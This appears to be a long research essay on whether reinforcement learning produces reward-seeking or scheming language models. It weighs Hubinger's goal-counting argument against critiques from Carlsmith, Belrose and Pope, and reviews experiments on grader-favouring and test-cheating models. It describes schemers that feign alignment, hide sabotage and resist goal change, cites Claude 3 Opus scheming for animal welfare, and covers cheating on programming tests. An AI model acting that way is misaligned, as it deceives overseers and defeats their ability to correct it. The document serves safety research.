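Højmark and colleagues did something close to this while checking their method. They instructed an open model, gpt-oss-120b, to act for the grader, for users or for OpenAI's leaders. For each authority, they kept the runs in which the model complied, removed the instruction, rewrote the model's reasoning as though pleasing that authority were its own aim, and trained a separate copy of the model on the edited runs. The three copies were meant to differ only in whom they served.

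On short programming tasks, each copy followed the preferences of the authority it was trained to please. Swapping the grader's and users' preferences changed how often the copy trained to please the grader used a particular coding style by 81 percentage points. The copy trained to please users was less reliable. On three other kinds of task, it still leaned slightly towards the grader, as gpt-oss-120b had before this training. The researchers give several reasons, including that original leaning and the weakness of the new training. In any case, the new tendency competed with an old one, as the attractions in the maze network did, which is a sign of messy goal-directedness.

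Training unrelated to allegiance could also strengthen the lean towards the grader. A version of gpt-oss-120b that other researchers had trained to cheat on programming tests shifted in the grader's favour by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the ordinary model. For Kimi K2.5, the average shift was 15 points in the version trained to cheat and 2 in the ordinary one. Learning to cheat seems to have had a broad effect on both models, as in emergent misalignment, but the effect was much larger in gpt-oss-120b.

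The design doesn't settle the most important question for scheming, which is whether a model wants approval for its own sake or to protect some other goal. Højmark and colleagues count both as reward-seeking, so the late version of o3 could be either a reward seeker or a schemer in Carlsmith's terms.

It is also unclear what the pointer refers to, since Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* considers some other fitness-seeking motives at least as plausible as caring about reward. There may not be a single pointer, because many separate habits of checking what the grader will reward could produce the same results as one stored aim. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular kind of task, and a model might think about graders when it writes code but never in conversation.

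Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's findings that, in about 5% of sampled training episodes, the activations of Claude Opus 4.8 showed signs that it was aware of a grader, although neither the prompt nor the model had mentioned one. In Claude Fable 5, editing activations against the representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training. The representation therefore helps cause the model's behaviour, as goal realists would expect, but it could be either part of a goal or a belief that various habits depend on.

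The effect may not be general. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no increase in reward-seeking.

### Which traits spread during reinforcement learning

One possible reason for such differences is that reinforcement learning spreads traits that happen to accompany reward, and these vary with the model and the tasks. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) studies this with the Price equation, which biologists use to describe evolution. It divides the change in a trait's average level into two parts. The *selection* part depends on how strongly the trait correlates with success, and the *transmission* part covers changes in the trait between generations.

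Suppose half of a model's answers to maths problems begin by restating the question. Of these, 60% are correct, compared with 40% of the others. If training made each kind of answer more common in proportion to its success, the restating kind would make up

(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 60%

of the next batch. The habit would spread even if it did nothing to help, because careful answers might simply happen to have it.

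Researchers trained a model on school maths problems, rewarding it only for correct answers, and tracked features of its activations. Features that correlated with reward at the start tended to increase, while uncorrelated features stayed near their original levels overall. In one version, they measured features at the network's twelfth layer and trained only the later layers. The same text then always produced the same measurements, so any change had to come from the model writing different text (selection) rather than from the same text producing different features (transmission).

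Training that works like this strengthens whatever accompanied success, useful or not. It doesn't choose a goal and install it, so the result could be a mixture of traits with no common purpose. This raises the question of when reward-seeking would spread faster than competing traits. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written by Teun van der Weij with colleagues from several organisations, sets out a mathematical framework for such questions, called trait selection decomposition. It quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, so that researchers can test arguments that have so far been mostly qualitative. An earlier post, *Physics of RL*, used a toy model to argue that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge.

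A rough calculation shows why. Suppose 1,000 rounds of training are spread evenly over 10 kinds of task. A habit that helps with only one kind is reinforced in 100 rounds, while working out what the grader rewards can help in all 1,000. With 100 kinds of task, the habit is reinforced in only 10 rounds, and the general strategy still in up to 1,000. In the toy model, even when reward-seeking was very rare at first, it could dominate by the end if the training was varied enough. The rarer it was at first, the more variety this took, and each tenfold drop in its initial frequency required multiplying the variety by about the same factor.

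If o3's training was more varied than Olmo 3's, this could explain why the effect appeared in o3 and not in Olmo 3, but nobody has tested that explanation. The prediction is also in some tension with EVOKE, where variety made agents better at pursuing whatever goal the user gave them. Doing what the user asks and doing what the grader rewards both work across environments, and they get the same score wherever the grader is accurate, so variety alone can't favour one over the other. Variety favours doing what the grader rewards only in environments where the two differ, such as when a program can pass its tests without doing what the user wanted. A schemer's strategy of scoring well to gain power later works in all the same environments as plain reward-seeking, so variety doesn't lead SGD to favour either.

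## What the goal count assumes, and what is left without a goal slot

Researchers have found no part of a language model that could hold the goal of making paperclips as easily as the goal of being honest. The goal count assumes that every model it compares has such a slot, so we need to know how much of the argument still holds if models don't. The count has problems even if they do.

### Comparing models by the length of their goals

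Hubinger (2022), in *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, gives the most explicit version of the comparison. He divides a model into a world model, a mesa-objective, which is the model's goal, and an optimisation procedure that finds ways to achieve that goal. He assumes training so demanding that a model can do well only if it understands the world and what its developers want. Every successful model then needs much the same world model and optimisation procedure. Only the mesa-objective differs, so we can compare models by how much information it takes to specify their goals.

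Hubinger describes three types of model with an analogy from Buck Shlegeris, in which God wants people to follow the Bible. Jesus Christ follows it because he has the same values as God. Martin Luther follows it because he wants to do whatever the Bible says, and he studies it to find out. Blaise Pascal would rather do mathematics, but he follows it to stay out of hell. A Christ model has the whole training objective written into its goal, a Luther model has a pointer to that objective, and a Pascal model is a schemer. Hubinger thinks there is essentially one possible Christ, a few Luthers, since there are several equivalent Bibles to point to, and a vast number of Pascals, since a Pascal can have any long-term goal.

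Hubinger connects the number of goals with their simplicity on the grounds that a goal that could be almost anything takes few bits to specify. Suppose each extra bit in a model's description halves the probability that training produces that model. Suppose too, with purely illustrative numbers, that the full training objective takes 500 bits, a pointer to it takes 40, and a simple long-term goal takes 20.

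| Type of model | Bits for its goal | Probability relative to the pointer model | The same, if scheming takes 35 extra bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full objective (Christ) | 500 | 2<sup>−460</sup> | 2<sup>−460</sup> |
| Pointer (Luther) | 40 | 1 | 1 |
| Schemer (Pascal) | 20 | 2<sup>20</sup> | 2<sup>−15</sup> |

The schemer's goal is 20 bits shorter than the pointer, which makes the schemer 2<sup>20</sup>, or about a million, times as likely. But suppose that deciding when to cooperate and when to defect takes 35 bits of machinery that the other models don't need. The schemer then takes 55 bits in total, 15 more than the pointer model, which makes the pointer model 2<sup>15</sup>, or about 33,000, times as likely. Which model is more likely depends on whether the extra machinery takes more or less than 20 bits. Hubinger's comparison can't settle this because it assumes the machinery takes no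 bits.

Hubinger has a reason for the assumption. A schemer has to work out that it should play along, but it can do this with the general reasoning that any capable model already has. Scheming would therefore make a model slower without making its description longer. He doesn't expect slowness to rule schemers out, because developers build larger models so that they can do more computation. He also cites a translation experiment in which models just large enough to fit their training data did worst on new data.

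Hubinger's best guess was that SGD favours schemers, but he thought it unclear by how much. If developers are 10 bits "underwater", as he puts it, a fairly simple change to training might be enough to favour aligned models, but at 10,000 bits they may have to redesign training completely.

He also warned that real models may not have three separate parts. Asked which type people are, he said they are a mixture, and that the clean version of his story is "almost certainly false" for AI too. He still expected the same analysis to show how much of each type a messy model would contain. That expectation needs a further argument, because we can add up the bits for a model's parts only if the parts are separate. If a model's goal also affects what it notices and what it is good at, changing the goal would change the number of bits needed for the rest of the model.

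### What a schemer already knows

In the discussion under *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Robert Kirk raised an objection that applies even to models with goal slots. A schemer can't pretend to be aligned unless its world model represents what training rewards. It has to reason along the lines of "I want paperclips, so for now I should do what the developers are training me to do." An aligned model could use the same concept in its own goal, which would be to do what the developers are training it to do. That goal might be about as short as the schemer's.

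Carlsmith, in *Simplicity arguments for scheming*, makes a similar point by comparing pleasure with wabi-sabi, a Japanese idea of beauty in imperfect and impermanent things. Wabi-sabi may be the harder concept to learn, but once someone understands both, pursuing wabi-sabi doesn't obviously take more machinery than pursuing pleasure.

In the worked example, this could reduce the pointer from 40 bits to around 20, and the schemer's advantage would disappear even before we added any machinery. An advantage would remain only if some concepts were easier to point to than others. Carlsmith imagines a model that stores its concepts in a numbered list, with pleasure at number 15 and wabi-sabi at number 125,355. The first number takes 4 bits to write and the second takes 17. This assumes that the model stores its concepts in such a list and that simpler concepts come earlier in it.

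Hubinger argues that a pointer is hard to get right. A duckling that follows the first thing it sees may end up following a human, and learning which animal is its mother won't change that. Similarly, a model might point to whatever a certain person says, and lose reward whenever the developers want something else. A schemer avoids this problem because it acts on its latest understanding of what training rewards. This gives it an advantage over a model with a badly chosen pointer, but a reward seeker would have much the same flexibility. Hubinger replies that reward is also hard to specify, since it could mean the result of a calculation or the number stored in a chip. A schemer faces the same ambiguity, but it can resolve it by reasoning instead of having the answer built in.

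Whether a small difference in length matters depends on why SGD favours simplicity. Carlsmith supposes that a model has 2<sup>50</sup> concepts, about a million billion, that could serve as goals. An efficient code needs at most 50 bits per concept on average, so choosing the goal with the shortest code instead of an average one shortens the code by at most 50 bits. If each bit takes up one of the network's weights, this frees at most 50 weights out of a trillion. That is negligible if SGD favours simplicity because it frees weights for other uses, the explanation Carlsmith finds most convincing. But if each extra bit halves a model's probability, as in the worked example, 50 bits change the probability by a factor of about 10<sup>15</sup>. Carlsmith doesn't take the halving rule for granted.

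The number of bits also depends on the language used to describe the model. In a language with a short built-in command for "what the developers want", the pointer could easily be shorter than any long-term goal. We would need to know which language, if any, matches the way SGD works.

### One simplest goal or many possible goals

A preference for simplicity is also a strange basis for counting goals. If SGD strongly favours simple goals, it should produce a model with the simplest goal that works, however many others there are. In Carlsmith's example, "maximise hydrogen" happens to be the simplest long-term goal, so we should expect training to produce hydrogen maximisers even if the training tasks were all about gold coins and never involved hydrogen.

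Carlsmith doubts this prediction, and people who worry about scheming usually imagine goals closer to the training task, such as having gold for all time. Concepts used often in training may become easier to turn into goals, but the concepts used most would include the task itself and the reward, so this would also help saints and reward seekers. He also points out that a bias towards simplicity may help networks learn because patterns in the world tend to be simple. That gives no reason for a model's goal to be simple, because there is no correct goal for it to discover.

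The number of goals could still matter if it grows quickly enough as goals get longer. Under the halving rule, a particular 20-bit goal is 2<sup>10</sup> times as likely as a particular 30-bit goal. If 2<sup>10</sup> 30-bit goals would lead to scheming, together they are as likely as the single shorter one. The objection is therefore not decisive, but anyone who argues from the number of goals has to show that it grows this quickly.

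Another reply is to imagine a program that ends with the words "The goal is" and then reads whatever random bits come next in the computer's memory. The program is short because it doesn't specify a goal, and it could end up with any of a huge number of goals. Counting goals and favouring simplicity are then nearly equivalent. But this works only if there is a place where random content functions as a goal. In a network without a goal slot, random changes to the weights would be more likely to damage its skills than to give it a coherent new goal.

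### Five assumptions behind the count

Suppose, then, that goals in trained models are mixed up with everything else. We can no longer take for granted that:

1. models with different goals have equally good engines;
2. they do equally well in training;
3. SGD can replace one goal with another cheaply;
4. a schemer's goal stops changing once it starts playing along;
5. a model's goal is enough to tell us which type of model it is.

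Any of these might still be true in a particular case, but it would need its own evidence.

The two factory-farm applicants described earlier, whom Carlsmith calls Bob and Fred, show how the first two assumptions can fail together. Bob is an animal rights advocate, and the compassion that gives him his goal also makes him worse at the job. If he had a goal slot, his wish for the wages would direct his abilities at the job just as well as Fred's love of the work does.

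Carlsmith extends this into what he calls the "not your passion" argument. He imagines two people who stack bricks for a million years, one because he loves stacking bricks and the other because he will eventually get a large payment to spend on making paperclips. Carlsmith would bet on the first to be better at stacking bricks. Much of a skill may consist of tastes and habits directed at the work itself, and calculating that the work will be rewarded may be a poor substitute for them.

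He finds the argument speculative and doesn't give it much weight. People get tired, have competing desires and care less about distant rewards, but an AI might have none of these problems. Language models learn many of their skills by predicting text, before the reinforcement learning that might make them schemers, so a schemer and a saint could share most of their skills. Even a real disadvantage might not matter if it were small, because developers stop training before it has eliminated every slightly inferior model.

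### Changing a goal, and keeping it

The third assumption is important to another of Hubinger's arguments, about the route training takes. Early in training, a coin-collecting model has a rough coin detector and other proxies for what earns reward. Later, it understands much more about the training process than these proxies capture. SGD could use that understanding by perfecting the proxies or replacing them with a pointer. Hubinger thinks it would be easier to turn the proxies into long-term goals. A model that wants coins forever can work out that it should do whatever training rewards, so one small change would put all its understanding to use.

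Kirk doubts that this change is small. The model must already be able to plan far ahead, and some proxies don't extend naturally into the future. "Start wrapping up this task" is a useful proxy near the end of an episode, but makes little sense as a goal for all time. Kirk also doubts that the gap between the model's understanding and its goals would appear. The model may learn about the training objective because it is already using that concept as a target, in which case its understanding and its goals would improve together.

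Messy goals make the change harder still. If a model collects coins through habits that respond to nearby coins, making its goal longer-term may not redirect those habits. Carlsmith thinks the change could require wider rebuilding, which SGD might never start because it follows small, immediate improvements.

Research on emergent misalignment is a partial counterexample, because a single rank-1 adapter can change how a model behaves on many subjects. A small change to a model's weights can therefore change its motives broadly. But the changes in behavior resembled a shift in character, and nobody has shown that SGD can install a long-term goal with an equally small change and leave the model's skills intact.

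The fourth assumption is that a schemer's goal will *crystallise*. Once a model is scheming, it earns the same reward whether its goal is coins, stamps or paperclips. Hubinger infers that SGD will then stop changing the goal and only improve the model's reasoning.

Carlsmith tests this idea by imagining an altruist who agrees to stack bricks in a desert for a million years in return for billions to spend on good causes afterwards. Meanwhile, a machine adjusts the altruist's brain to reinforce whatever led to better stacking. If altruism sat in a separate slot, the altruist could protect it by trying hard to stack well. Carlsmith thinks the altruist might well learn to love fine brickwork and feel revolted by badly placed bricks. The machine can't easily improve the skill without also changing the feelings that are part of it.

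A clean goal slot wouldn't guarantee crystallisation either. Katja Grace pointed out to Carlsmith that if wanting paperclips and wanting staples lead to the same score, the score doesn't stop SGD from turning one into the other. Hubinger allows that regularisation, such as weight decay, could also change the goal, since it alters weights for reasons besides the score. A clean goal may therefore drift because nothing keeps it fixed, just as a messy one may change because it is bound up with skills that training is improving.

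This matters because protecting its goal is the usual reason for a model to scheme. A paperclip maximiser that expects to become a staple maximiser has much less reason to behave well in training, and Carlsmith guesses that it wouldn't. The simplicity argument weakens that reason further, because if SGD keeps pushing goals towards the simplest one, a model with any other goal can't expect to keep it by behaving well.

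Scheming could still make sense if the goal changed only a little. A model that wants paperclips might be content to want blue paperclips instead. Someone like Bob, after decades at the farm with the machine attached, might become hardened to the animals and still donate his wages. A model might also comply with training because resisting would change its goals even more.

### The extra reasoning in a schemer

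The 35 bits of extra machinery in the worked example stood for whatever a schemer needs and other models don't. Carlsmith suggests that schemers require cleaner goal-directedness than other models, so a messy model might need a lot of extra machinery to become one. AlphaStar, for example, would have to become much more goal-directed than StarCraft requires before it could scheme. If other kinds of work also require less goal-directedness than scheming does, training on that work won't supply the rest. The gap is probably smaller for models trained on long, varied projects, because those projects already require a lot of planning.

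Carlsmith lists the extra reasoning that scheming requires. A schemer has to decide to play along and keep checking whether it is time to stop. It may also sabotage its developers' work in the meantime, which means hiding the evidence. Carlsmith compares the checking to planning a crime in a surveillance state where the police constantly stage false opportunities.

He then makes a rough estimate of whether a simpler goal is worth this extra work. If a network can perform 10,000 steps in sequence on each input, and deciding to play along takes ten of them, the decision uses 0.1% of the available steps. Suppose also that a model with a trillion weights uses 1% of them to represent 10,000 concepts such as honesty. Each concept takes a million weights, so leaving one out of the goal saves at most 0.0001% of the total.

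Carlsmith concludes that the extra reasoning probably outweighs the simpler goal. He also thinks both effects could easily be smaller than that of an unrelated choice, such as when to stop training. The estimate applies most naturally to a network that must decide afresh on every input. A model could instead store the conclusion "do well in training" and skip the reasoning. But SGD might then keep the stored conclusion and remove the goal that led to it, leaving a model that tries to do well in training and has no further plan.

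Quintin Pope argues that the extra reasoning invalidates the count altogether. He imagines someone claiming that image generators secretly draw a llama in their early layers, delete it, and then draw what the user asked for. There are many possible llamas and only one way to draw none, so a naive count would favour the secret llamas. But the count should be of settings of the network's weights, not of llamas. Drawing a llama takes circuits that require particular values for many weights, and a network that doesn't need those circuits can give the same weights almost any values, so more settings produce no llama.

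Suppose the reasoning that leads from a secret goal to good behaviour uses 50 weights, each with ten possible values, and that a billion different goals would work. If each goal requires one particular setting of those weights, 10<sup>9</sup> settings produce a schemer. If the model can do well without the reasoning, all 10<sup>50</sup> settings are acceptable. Each additional goal adds one setting that produces a schemer, but each additional weight the reasoning requires multiplies by ten the number of settings available to a model that does without it.

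Hubinger replied that the other models also have to work out how to do well in training, and that a stored description of what gets rewarded would take up weights too. Reasoning from a long-term goal might be an easier way to reach the same answer, whereas drawing a llama contributes nothing to the final picture. He is right that we can't call the schemer's reasoning superfluous without knowing what it replaces. But his comparison assumes that every successful model already understands the training objective, which leaves less for the schemer's reasoning to replace.

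In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope add two reasons to think networks are biased against scheming. Deep networks behave somewhat like collections of shallower ones, which are bad at long chains of reasoning. Networks also tend to learn functions whose output changes little with small changes in input, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour dramatically in response to subtle signs that it could escape.

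The first reason is weaker for models that write out their reasoning. The second is also limited, because language models already respond sharply to small differences, such as the word "not" in an instruction. Both reasons count mainly against scheming that a model does entirely within a single pass.

### Models that fit no single type

The last of the five assumptions lets us sort models by their goals. Carlsmith warns that we should also ask whether any of his four types fits a given model even roughly. We might know that a model does well in training without knowing whether its behaviour elsewhere would serve any consistent goal.

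A messy model could be honest with users out of habit, think about the grader when it writes code, and act on a long-term aim only when something in the conversation brings it up. Claude 3 Opus is a real example, since it schemes for animal welfare in some contexts but rarely otherwise. Counting it as either a schemer or a non-schemer would leave out the information that matters most, which is when it schemes and how far it will go. The claim that there are "more" schemers than non-schemers has no clear meaning until someone decides how to count such models.

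### What survives without a slot

Human goals are messy too, and people still scheme. In the discussion under *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, one commenter pointed out that job-seekers, politicians and people taking tests often misrepresent their motives to get ahead. The commenter thought this made scheming by AI worth considering but didn't make it very likely. These examples show that a mind without a goal slot can conceal its aims when it is being selected. They also show that people can manage the extra reasoning that concealment takes, at least when they live among others they can sometimes fool.

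The hazy counting argument doesn't require a literal goal slot either. For a messy model, the "lots of ways" to become a schemer could be different routes through training. One model might reflect on its coin-related habits and adopt a long-term goal, while another might learn to play a character who hides its intentions. But listing possible goals doesn't give us a list of these routes. Carlsmith describes the hazy argument as mainly a move towards agnosticism about what SGD tends to produce.

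Belrose and Pope think their criticisms apply equally to the hazy version. They parody it by arguing that there seem to be lots of ways for a network to memorise its training examples and fail on new ones, so we should take that possibility seriously too. Many researchers once found this reasoning persuasive, but networks usually generalise well.

The parody is a good reason to abandon a hazy argument when there is direct evidence against its conclusion. But the evidence about scheming is less direct. Developers can detect memorisation by testing a network on new examples, but a competent schemer would pass most such tests. The success of deep learning is therefore good evidence about whether networks learn the behaviour we want, but weaker evidence about why they behave that way.

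The failure of the goal count doesn't show that schemers are rare. Schemers might be at a disadvantage for other reasons, such as their extra reasoning and their lack of interest in the task, but nobody knows how large these effects are. Some arguments for expecting schemers, including Hubinger's argument about the route training takes, don't depend on counting goals and have to be judged on their own assumptions.

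### What a better count would have to specify

A replacement would have to count settings of a network's weights, or the mechanisms those settings produce, instead of goals. It would need to specify at least:

1. how probable each setting is before the reward has any influence, given the network's design and earlier training;
2. how well a model has to score, and how small a disadvantage training can detect;
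3. which settings SGD can reach through a series of small improvements;
4. what counts as scheming in a model with mixed motives, including one that schemes only sometimes.

The third item may matter more for some kinds of training than for others. Hubinger cites experiments by Mingard and colleagues, who compared training with drawing weights at random and keeping only the networks that fit the data. The probability of getting a particular solution was fairly similar under the two methods. If that were true of large language models, the route training takes would matter little, and a count could concentrate on the random starting weights. Hubinger also cites research in which training the language model BERT repeatedly on the same data produced models that sometimes behaved very differently on new tasks. If large language models vary in this way because of the route training takes, we would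 also need to know what the model learned first.

One commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay sketched a way to count goals for a model that does have a goal slot. The slot holds some combination of the model's predictions about the future, and the model chooses actions to maximize it. A capable model makes many long-range predictions but needs only one prediction of reward, so a randomly chosen combination would be much more likely to depend on long-term outcomes than to match reward almost exactly. This is a more careful measure than a list of nouns, though the commenter wasn't sure it was the right one. To apply it to a network without a slot, we would first have to say which combinations of habits, beliefs and plans amount to wanting something in the long term.
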